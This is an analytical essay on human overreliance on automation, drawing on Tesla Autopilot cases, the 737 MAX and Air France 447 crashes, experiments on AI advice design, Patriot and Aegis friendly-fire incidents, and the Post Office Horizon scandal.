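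The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In November 2026 Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict. The plaintiffs argue that the driver was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*), while Tesla blames the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). These positions are at least partly compatible, since a driver can be both misled and reckless. The Washington Legal Foundation adds that the jury held the driver primarily responsible (2026, *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*).

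### Limits on marketing

The case for limiting what companies can claim is that drivers who believe a car drives itself have little reason to supervise it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which has gone furthest in limiting such claims, objected to Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a statement on its website that the system could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative law judge agreed that the names were misleading and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars. The DMV adopted the judge's findings but gave the company 60 days to change its use of "Autopilot" before any suspension of its dealer licence (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

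Tesla complied. It had already renamed the other system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and by February 2026 it had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Electrek (2026), an electric vehicle news site, reports that Tesla had dropped Autopilot as a product in the United States a month earlier.

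Companies also use safety statistics as marketing. In a June letter to the regulator, Senator Markey's office (2026) warned that Tesla's claims about FSD may affect how drivers use it. The way a company counts crashes can greatly change how safe its cars appear. Tesla typically publishes the distance driven per crash that sets off an airbag or similar device, but NHTSA found that only 18% of police-reported crashes involve airbag deployment. A car that was no safer than average would therefore appear more than five times safer if such a figure were compared with the rate for all police-reported crashes.

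A ruling that a name is misleading does not show how many crashes a better name would prevent. Some buyers may never have read the advertising. In a separate lawsuit over Tesla's claims about self-driving hardware, a federal appeals court found no proof that every member of the proposed groups of customers had seen the claims, according to *Tòa phúc thẩm Mỹ hủy quyết định cho phép kiện tập thể*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. Tesla also says it has repeatedly told drivers that they must be ready to intervene. If drivers discount those warnings after months of smooth driving, they may discount a cautious name as well. Honest marketing costs little and is worth requiring, but it probably has the most effect before drivers form habits.

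### Monitoring the driver

Driver monitoring does not depend on what the driver believes. Sensors in the steering wheel detect the driver's hands, or a camera tracks the driver's eyes, and the car warns the driver when attention seems to lapse. If the driver keeps ignoring the warnings, a lockout disables the feature. NHTSA holds that every Level 2 car should have engagement checks suited to what its system can do. The NTSB also wants better monitoring, citing crashes in which existing monitoring failed.

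In two of these crashes, Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia in early 2024, killing three people. Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, reports that neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away. The NTSB found that both drivers had over-relied on the system and that the driver monitoring had failed to detect glances away from the road. Ford replied that investigators had found no equipment failures in BlueCruise.

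In San Antonio, the driver received two alerts to watch the road in the 30 seconds before the crash, according to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*. A better camera might have caught more of the driver's glances, but it could not have made the driver act on the alerts. A lockout after repeated lapses could make people more careful on later trips, but it may come too late for the trip when they first stop paying attention. In Philadelphia, the driver was drunk and using her phone while travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. Monitoring that recognised impairment might have helped, but a lesson about BlueCruise probably would not have.

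### Training, and drivers who saw the obstacle

Kahn and colleagues base their recommendation of qualification standards on the Tesla case. One way to apply it to cars would be to require a licence endorsement, an extra entry that drivers earn by passing a test, as motorcyclists in the United States do. Pilots already have to qualify for particular types of aircraft. A test for drivers would be harder to keep current than one for pilots, because a software update can change two million cars within weeks.

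A short lesson could teach drivers that turning the wheel may cancel the automatic steering but leave the cruise control on, and that they should not use Autopilot on slippery roads. These two subjects cover 256 of the 467 recorded crashes, or 55%, although nobody has shown how many of them a lesson would have prevented. All 13 fatal crashes were in the remaining group, where the driver failed to respond to something in the car's path. A lesson would probably help less with these, because most drivers already know that they should avoid obstacles.

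*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports a Volvo experiment on whether such drivers need more knowledge or more attention. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had people drive on a test track using highly reliable automation that they had to supervise. After about 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automation did not avoid. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had also been told explicitly about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

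With so few drivers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 39%. The true figure on public roads could be lower still, because people on a manufacturer's test track may assume they are safe, and some may not have thought a rubbish bag worth avoiding. But the drivers who failed were plainly looking. They apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle and did not realise in time that it wouldn't.

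This is a serious problem for any remedy based on knowledge alone, because a driver can correctly answer in writing that the car may not stop for a stationary vehicle and still expect it to stop for the one ahead. It is an equal problem for monitoring, since a camera would have judged these drivers attentive. The result does not show that instruction is useless, because most drivers avoided the obstacle and instruction may have helped some of them.

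The drivers who crashed lacked practice in noticing that the car was not going to act. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, students who had received only a warning did much better at the second missed alarm, after a single real failure. A course for drivers could therefore include a surprise failure in a simulator or on a track. Using one as a test is harder, because candidates who know that the car will fail during a 20-minute test will watch for it. Passing would be weak evidence of how they will drive after six uneventful months.

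## How design encourages or checks overreliance

Unlike drivers, airline pilots train for years, so when a crew loses control of an aircraft, the accident can show how much depends on the automation's design. Design matters just as much in software that gives advice, where researchers can change one feature at a time and count the resulting errors.

### Hard and soft limits in the cockpit

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly without damage or loss of control. Kahn and colleagues contrast how Airbus and Boeing aircraft respond when a pilot is about to leave it. Airbus sets hard limits, so if the pilot pulls the stick back too far, the computers raise the nose only as far as the envelope allows. Boeing sets soft limits, which warn the pilot but let the pilot override them.

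A hard limit protects passengers from a pilot's errors, but leaves the pilot less room to correct a computer working from false data. A soft limit lets the pilot overrule the computer when it is faulty, but also when it is sound and the pilot is confused. Kahn and colleagues judge both approaches effective when a manufacturer applies them consistently. In the accidents they describe, the aircraft stopped behaving as its pilots had learned to expect.

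### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the aircraft's nose pointed too high, MCAS automatically pushed it down so that the plane would handle like earlier 737s, as Creedy (2019) explains in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The official account is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. Maintenance crews had missed a badly calibrated sensor, even though the previous crew had also had trouble controlling the aircraft, according to The Phnom Penh Post. The sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. MCAS, an automated flight-control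 system, relied on this sensor alone and could not check its readings against another. When the readings were wrong, MCAS forced the nose down, and the pilots had never learned how to respond quickly to such a malfunction, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reports. Neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS.

On 10 March 2019 a similar malfunction brought down Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The crash killed 157 people (HeraldNet, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*), raising the total death toll from the two crashes to 346.

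The Lion Air crash involved ignorance of MCAS rather than overreliance on it, since nobody had told the pilots about the system and they struggled against what it did. Ignorance is a less certain explanation for the Ethiopian crash more than four months later, because that crew may have known more.

Boeing, however, relied too much on the pilots. It made them the final safeguard against a fault it had not described to them. Its hazard assessment assumed that a crew would respond in a certain way if MCAS activated wrongly. Kahn and colleagues cite an NTSB review of the two crashes and a third flight that narrowly avoided crashing. The three crews responded differently from one another, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

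The design was one of several causes of the crash. According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), Indonesian investigators listed nine factors and concluded that Boeing's contribution started the chain of events but would not have led to disaster without the others.

### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The times below come from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air-safety investigators. The entry on leaving the flight envelope comes from AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*.

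| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 02:02 | The captain leaves the cockpit to two co-pilots |
| About 02:08 | The crew turns 12 degrees left, probably to avoid bad weather |
| 02:10:05 | The speed readings become wrong and the autopilot disconnects |
| Less than a minute later | The co-pilots' control inputs take the aircraft out of its flight envelope |
| About 02:11:35 | The captain returns; the aircraft has stalled |
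| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board |

Ice had probably blocked the Pitot probes, tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. Without consistent speed readings, the autopilot disconnected and the co-pilots had to fly the aircraft themselves. The flight controls also switched to "alternate law", a set of rules without the usual hard protection against stalling. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover.

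The co-pilots did not connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for handling it, and according to AVweb, neither had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude. BEA found that the crew never diagnosed the stall. Just over four minutes passed between the first wrong reading and the impact.

This was a failed handover of control. The autopilot disengaged when it should have, but it passed a difficult task without notice to people who were not ready for it. The crew did not act on the most important output, the stall warning, which was correct. That is closer to underreliance than to overreliance in the sense of following a wrong output, but "underreliance" also fits poorly because it suggests that the crew heard the warning and dismissed it. Kahn and colleagues report that a flurry of other alerts made it extremely hard to tell what was happening. They also mention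 a concern that automation had weakened pilots' manual skills, which is a slower effect of relying on it.

### The case for consistent design

Kahn and colleagues' recommendation on technical design, based on these accidents, is to "value and enforce consistent design and design philosophies that account for human factors". They consider this most important for systems that will probably be upgraded. A manufacturer that departs from its design philosophy should justify the change and explain it to existing users, and industries should develop common standards where possible.

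Both accidents give this some support. Boeing's pilots were used to having the final say, but MCAS repeatedly acted against them. Airbus's pilots flew for four minutes without the stall protection they were used to.

But Boeing added MCAS for the sake of consistency. It wanted the MAX to handle like older 737s, so it used software that could move the nose without pilot input. Designers therefore have to choose what to keep the same. The MAX case suggests that it matters more to preserve the division of authority between pilot and computer, and to tell pilots when it changes, than to preserve the handling.

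Consistency would not have fixed the other weaknesses, because a design can rely on a single sensor consistently on every aircraft. A second sensor would at least have let the software detect a disagreement between the two. In the Airbus case, alternate law was an established part of the design, so there was no departure from the usual design to tell pilots about. The co-pilots needed practice in what to do when the protection disappeared, and a clearer display while it was happening.

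The call for common standards is also hard to reconcile with the finding that two opposite design philosophies both work. Few pilots switch between Airbus and Boeing aircraft, because cross-training is costly, so consistency within each manufacturer matters more to them than consistency between the two. The recommendation is sensible, but it is based on a few accidents, and nobody has measured how many errors a consistent design prevents.

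### Asking for a judgment first

MCAS moved the aircraft itself, whereas most AI tools offer advice that a person can reject. A designer can make rejecting it easier by asking users for their own judgment before showing the system's answer. Users who see the answer first tend to start from it, which psychologists call anchoring. If they have already made a judgment, they will notice when the system's answer differs and have a reason to look into it.

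Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea along with two others. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. Each participant tried two of six designs. One offered no AI, and two showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The other three used "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt the habit of accepting an answer quickly. One asked people to decide before seeing the suggestion, one made them wait 30 seconds for it, and one showed it only on request.

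The table gives the share of meals for which participants found the right ingredient to remove. Buçinca and colleagues report the figures for wrong suggestions and for all meals. The figures for correct suggestions are estimates calculated from those two, given that the AI was right three-quarters of the time.

| Design | AI wrong | AI right | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | about 40% | 42% |
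| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | about 72% | 56% |
| Forcing functions | 27% | about 67% | 57% |

The forcing functions reduced the overreliance rate from 64% to 48%, but people still did much worse with wrong advice than with none. Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that participants also rejected more good advice. On these estimates, forcing people to think gains 19 points when the AI is wrong and loses 5 when it is right, so it improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than

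5 ÷ (19 + 5) = 0.21

or about one time in five. The loss of 5 points is uncertain enough that the real threshold could be far lower or higher. As with the reviewers earlier, it also matters which errors do more harm.

The three forcing functions did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore supports interrupting people in some way, but it is only weak evidence that asking for a judgment first works best. That design also has the clearest drawback, since it saves no work for users who must do the whole task before seeing the answer and is useless to anyone who cannot do the task.

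Showing the suggestion only on request takes less time, but it depends on people knowing when they need help. In a controlled experiment with generative AI, Qiao, Vermeulen and colleagues found that participants' choices often differed from the best ones (*To Use or Not to Use*, 2025). They called the two kinds of gap the "gulf of impatience" and the "gulf of overreliance".

### Why people dislike having to think

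Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people liked least the designs that protected them most, but the evidence for it is mixed. Participants rated the forcing functions as more complex than the designs that showed the suggestion at once (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked the forcing functions slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. The stronger evidence is a correlation in which participants who liked and trusted a design more did worse when its advice was wrong.

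Some dislike would be reasonable, because a forcing function delays the user on every case but helps only on the few where the system is wrong. Suppose a 30-second wait achieves the average gain of 19 points. Over 12 meals, with three wrong suggestions, the participant waits six minutes and avoids 0.57 errors, or one per ten and a half minutes of waiting. If the AI were wrong only once in 50 cases, avoiding one error would take more than two hours of waiting. Users also notice each delay but may never learn that it prevented an error.

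Friction can also be too strong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, cites research in which too much disruption increased people's mental load and reduced their performance or trust.

Forcing functions may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of fully correct decisions (choosing the right ingredient to remove and the best substitute) from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on this trait. Among low scorers, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved by about the same amount on the easier choice of what to remove. This suggests that forcing functions can get most people to look again without getting all of them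 to work through a hard problem.

### Explanations

An explanation should let the user see where the system's reasoning goes wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2020) tested this with more than 1,500 paid participants, who judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Some participants saw only its answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review or a short argument for an answer.

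Explaining the AI's answers did not significantly improve people's accuracy on any of the tasks. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% with them. People who saw an explanation did better when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and logic questions they did worse when it was wrong. The explanations made people agree with the AI more often without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. On book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot its errors.

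Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, thought that earlier studies had chosen tasks where explanations saved people no effort. They asked 340 participants to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Half saw only the suggested exit. The rest also saw the AI's route highlighted, and it went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

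The highlighted route made no difference to overreliance in small mazes and no clear difference in medium ones. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues then gave another 170 people the route in words ("left, up, right, up"). These people overrelied more than those who saw the highlighted route, and about as much as those who got no explanation.

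The earlier model accounts for this pattern. A check is worth making when p × d × L, the expected loss it avoids, exceeds its cost. Without an explanation, a user can check an exit only by solving the maze. An explanation changes that user's behaviour if

cost of checking the explanation < p × d × L < cost of doing the task

Suppose that finding out whether the AI is right is worth 30 seconds of a participant's time. The other times below are also invented.

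| Maze and explanation | Time to solve it alone | Time to check the explanation | When the participant checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, highlighted route | 10 seconds | 8 seconds | With or without the explanation |
| Large, highlighted route | 120 seconds | 20 seconds | Only with the explanation |
| Large, written route | 120 seconds | 90 seconds | Never |

People don't need an explanation for a small maze because they can solve it quickly. A written route through a large maze doesn't help them either, because following it takes nearly as much work as solving the maze.

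This may also explain the results of Bansal and colleagues. Participants needed only about 17 seconds to judge a review, so an explanation could not save them much time. The logic questions took about a minute, but participants had to work out most of the question themselves to find the flaw in an argument for a wrong answer. In a sample of written comments, 29 people mentioned using the explanations to read faster and 17 mentioned using them to check the AI.

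Checking was unusually easy in the maze study because every wrong route contained a visible mistake. Errors in real explanations are rarely so clear. Some explanations may also make the system seem competent, so that users think it less likely to be wrong and check less, even though checking has become easier. That could be why explanations increased agreement with wrong answers in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, while the written routes in the maze study, which have no persuasive content, did not.

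### Confidence displays

A confidence display shows the user how likely an answer is to be right, so that the user can concentrate on the doubtful ones. It works only if the figures are calibrated, meaning that answers shown with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The model that Bansal and colleagues used for reviews gave badly calibrated scores, so they had to correct the scores before showing them to anyone.

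After the correction, the AI's confidence scores helped indicate where its errors were. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made eight errors, seven of them among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. A reader who rechecked only those 25 and made no mistakes would have raised accuracy from 84% to 98%. Participants reached only 89% on beer reviews. Some reported setting a cut-off, such as trusting anything above 85%. This saves time but doesn't catch confident mistakes, like the eighth error.

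Every participant who saw the AI's answer also saw its confidence, so the experiment cannot show how much the confidence figure added. In the meal experiment, telling people when the AI was unsure made no significant difference.

Designers can also use an AI's confidence to decide when it should warn users. Bansal and colleagues tested an "adaptive" explanation that gave reasons for one answer when the AI was confident and for two when it was not. People agreed less often with the low-confidence answers, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. People warned that an answer may be wrong still have to find the right one.

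### Evidence in place of an answer

A system can also supply information without recommending a decision. A legal research tool, for example, might retrieve the cases for and against a claim without stating who should win. The user then has no recommendation to accept, which removes the usual cause of commission errors. Bansal and colleagues suggest software that summarises the best evidence for every option. They also describe an earlier quiz-playing design in which the computer found relevant documents and people did the reasoning.

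They warn that this design may cancel the gain in speed, which is often the reason for buying the system. It also leaves room for omission errors, because a user may assume that the evidence is complete. Their pilot study tested a similar design, which highlighted the evidence for both possible answers but still recommended one. Participants who saw both sets of evidence resisted wrong recommendations better than those who saw evidence for one answer, but did less well when the recommendation was right.

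### Chatbots and direct answers

The meal and maze studies used simulated AI, whereas a modern chatbot gives its answer and explanation together in fluent text. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, summarises a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which language models' explanations made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike. A source they could check or an inconsistency they could notice helped people tell the two apart, which agrees with the maze results. Checking is easier when a link opens at the relevant sentence than when the user has to search a list of long documents.

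Reliance on chatbots also varies with how inclined people are to think. In experiments on what researchers call "cognitive surrender", participants solved puzzles with an AI assistant that sometimes gave faulty answers. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, people who generally trusted technology more followed the faulty answers more often, while people who enjoy deep thinking rejected them more often. In a second experiment with 485 participants, half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit generally lowered accuracy, but participants still relied strongly on the assistant.

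All these trials compare designs over a single short session, but a design's effect may change with use. Describing his own research in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that formats built for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, were associated with reliance that grew over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. Formats that supported users' own deliberation encouraged less reliance.

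Spatola's article gives no error rates, so the size of the effect is unclear, and because the finding is an association, the format alone may not have caused it. But the finding fits the feedback loop described earlier, in which people check less after a run of good answers. An organisation could therefore choose the wrong design if it tests too early. In the first week, a tool that gives direct answers will probably be faster and more popular than one that makes people work through the evidence, and if it makes few mistakes that week, it may look just as accurate. To compare overreliance on the two tools, the organisation would have to let staff use each for some time and then count the wrong answers they accept.

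## How an organisation's policies shape reliance, and how to maintain them

An organisation decides when its staff may use a tool, how long they have to check its output and what happens to them if they disagree with it. These rules can matter as much as the tool. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are similar air-defence systems, but the two services gave their crews nearly opposite instructions. Crews of both systems have still shot down aircraft that posed no threat.

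Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide defensive missiles towards them. Kahn and colleagues describe similar settings for both. At the most manual setting, a person decides whether each radar track is friendly, unknown or hostile. At an intermediate setting, the system identifies threats and a person decides whether to fire. At the most automatic setting, the system fires on anything that meets preset conditions unless a person stops it.

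### Patriot and the automatic mode

When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use its automatic mode. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, explains in *Patriot Wars* that engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a Cold War system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Army gave this instruction because Patriot operates lower down, where it is easier to mistake one object for another.

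That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to direct each step of the response. Crews switched to automatic mode and appeared to succeed, although critics later disputed how many missiles they had hit. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

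During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In the first case, the software classified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire. In the second, it reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that in a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery that had locked its radar on to him.

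The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, identified three shortfalls. The radio equipment used to tell friend from foe performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot units received too little information from other radars and command posts to know what was happening around them. Finally, the Army had trained operators to trust the software and follow a largely automatic procedure, which would have suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged.

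With this ratio, even a very accurate system is dangerous. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or about 0.005%. But US Patriot units fired at only 11 targets, and two of them (18%) were friendly aircraft. A crew that knows only the first figure might reasonably trust the system, but knowing the second should make them want to check before firing.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that the Army had evidence from operational tests before the war that Patriot misclassified targets, but that this information never reached operators' training or procedures. The prevailing culture instead favoured "trusting the system without question". An Army board of inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgment. The Army also assessed crews on these routines, so a crew could qualify without showing that it knew when to overrule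 the system.

A policy introduced after the first shootdown contributed to the second. Commanders wanted time for a second look before firing, so they had units keep their launchers on standby, but they left the system in automatic mode. When the false missile track appeared, the officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The policy had added a human decision, but the person making it did not know, or forgot under pressure, what the order would do. The board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

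An Army briefing after the war recommended operating Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). By then the Air Force had barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, although ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask for it. The Army came to accept that two people in a van could no longer run an engagement, and later tried out a new command post that resembled the combat centre of an Aegis cruiser. Hawley observed that errors like those of 2003 still occurred during the trial. Ten years later he wrote that the Army had added exercises based on the shootdowns but had not substantially lengthened the training.

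### Aegis and Iran Air Flight 655

The Navy puts more weight on human decisions. Kahn and colleagues report that several qualified sailors help to identify each radar track, and can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may malfunction, but it does not show what the Navy taught crews before their worst mistake, in 1988. Doubting the equipment does not always make people cautious. The same manual says that if time is short and the aircraft does not send the correct reply, the crew must assume that it is an enemy.

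On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board (Los Angeles Times, *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*). The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. About seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the launch, and the captain knew of a possible air threat for less than four of them.

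The official account, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), concludes that Aegis worked as designed and collected accurate data. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but according to the investigation, the system could not determine an aircraft's type. It recorded a civilian identification code and a steady climb, and the crew had to interpret them.

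The crew erred on both points. The operator who queried aircraft for their codes left the equipment aimed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds after the airliner had taken off. The equipment probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, and the operator announced that the approaching contact was an F-14 fighter. Another officer later called out that it might be a commercial flight. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge this, but the crew continued to identify the contact as an F-14.

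Shortly before the launch, a sailor reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although Aegis showed it climbing past 12,000 feet. The officer who advised the captain on air threats could have checked the altitude on the display in front of him, but passed the report on. He later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. The large screens the captain was watching could not show altitude in real time.

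Having more people involved did not give the captain independent checks. Three others supported the report of a descent, but investigators could not tell whether they had reached that view separately. If each of four people misreads a display 10% of the time, all four will be wrong together once in 10,000 cases when they read it independently, but once in ten when three of them repeat what the first one says. The captain had also weakened another check by moving his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him and leaving an inexperienced officer in the old position.

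Investigators thought that stress had led the sailor to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack he expected. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy history, gives a different explanation. The computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one, 4474, to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, the crew gave him accurate data on the jet instead of the airliner. The 1988 investigation does not list this as a cause, but its timeline shows an operator selecting track 4474 when it belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots, almost exactly the speed in the report Cox describes. If Cox is right, the confusing numbering system was partly to blame, along with the crew.

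Senior officers also disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. The regional commander thought it may have been pivotal, while the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted it would have settled the decision either way. The investigating admiral wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had used only the system's own data.

Kahn and colleagues present the case as a bias against automation. It meets the definition of underreliance, since the crew ignored correct output. But the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, relied on Aegis too much. He had correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner but, according to Cox, did not pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had better information.

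### What a comparison of two cases can prove

The comparison shows that two organisations can govern similar systems very differently, and that fatal errors can happen under either approach. It cannot show that the Army's policy caused more overreliance than the Navy's, because much else differed. The crew that shot down the Tornado had seconds to decide and little outside information, while the captain of the Vincennes had minutes and a full combat centre but was also fighting gunboats. The accidents happened 15 years apart. Kahn and colleagues also chose the cases because they ended badly, and do not report how often crews of either system correctly followed or overruled it, so nobody can compare error rates under the two policies.

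The history of Patriot alone is somewhat better evidence, because the Army went from forbidding the automatic mode to making it the default. But the Army also changed the software, the targets and the training in those years. The clearest evidence comes from tracing a single policy to its result, as with the launchers on standby. This shows how a rule can contribute to an error, but not how often.

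Giving people more control also has a drawback. Hawley, who criticised the Army for trusting Patriot too much, accepts that human operators could not keep up with a large missile attack and that a high level of automation is sometimes necessary. A policy that suits one kind of attack may be wrong for another, even with the same equipment.

### A legal presumption that computers work

The law can turn an assumption that a system is right into a formal rule. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary (Green, 2023, *Computer says guilty*). Until its repeal, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who wanted to use computer evidence to show that the system was working properly. The section was repealed in 2000, according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*.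 Computer Weekly reports that the repeal followed a recommendation from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform.

The Post Office relied on the legal presumption that computers operate correctly when it prosecuted sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, for theft and fraud. Its evidence was shortfalls reported by Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, from Bentham's Gaze, describes how courts imprisoned or fined people, or confiscated their property, on this basis. A High Court judge found only in December 2019 that errors in Horizon could have caused such shortfalls.

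A defendant could in theory rebut the presumption, but only with evidence of faults in a system that the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled. A conviction could then make Horizon look more reliable, just as the bookkeeper counted each error she missed as a success.

The presumption also fails to account for how rare theft may be, which can make most reports false, as with alarms for rare faults. If 10 out of 10,000 branches have a dishonest manager, software that reports all 10 thefts and a false shortfall at 50 other branches is correct for 99.5% of branches. But five out of six of the shortfalls it reports are false, and a court that presumes the software is correct would start by assuming that each one is real.

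Testing users' knowledge would not have solved this problem. The sub-postmasters who disputed Horizon's figures used the system every day and were right, but managers, lawyers and courts had the power to decide whether it was wrong.

In January 2025 the UK government opened a 12-week call for evidence on whether to change the rule. Its *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* acknowledged that the scandal had exposed the limits of the presumption. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reported that the rule was still in force after the public inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025, and called for urgent reform.

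The presumption survives partly because it saves time. Thimbleby notes in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* that it speeds up litigation by avoiding technical arguments about reliability, and the justice ministry has warned that requiring proof for every device could slow cases down. One compromise would be to keep the presumption for undisputed records but require the system's operator to disclose its known faults once somebody challenges a result.

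### Quotas, volume and blame

Few offices have a written rule that staff must treat the software as right, but work targets can have the same effect. For example, a reviewer who works seven hours a day and needs 12 minutes to check a case properly can check 35 cases a day. If her manager sets a quota of 60, she has seven minutes for each and must skim them all or approve some without looking.

A rise in volume has the same result even if nobody changes the quota or the rules. He and colleagues (July 2026) studied 802 software developers whose output of code for review doubled. Reviewers then have half as long for each piece of code, unless their hours also double or each piece becomes quicker to check.

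Blame can discourage a reviewer from objecting even when she has time to check. Suppose that approving a wrong output costs her an amount A in reputation, and overriding a right one costs her B. If she thinks the chance that the output is wrong is *q*, overriding is safer for her when

q × A > (1 − q) × B, or q > B ÷ (A + B)

If approving a wrong output and overriding a correct one are equally bad for a user, she will override whenever the output is more likely wrong than right. But suppose managers excuse approved errors because "the computer said so" and treat a mistaken override as her own fault. If this makes a mistaken override nine times as bad for her as an approved error, she will not override until she is 90% sure the output is wrong. If managers blamed her only for approving errors, she would reject good outputs to protect herself.

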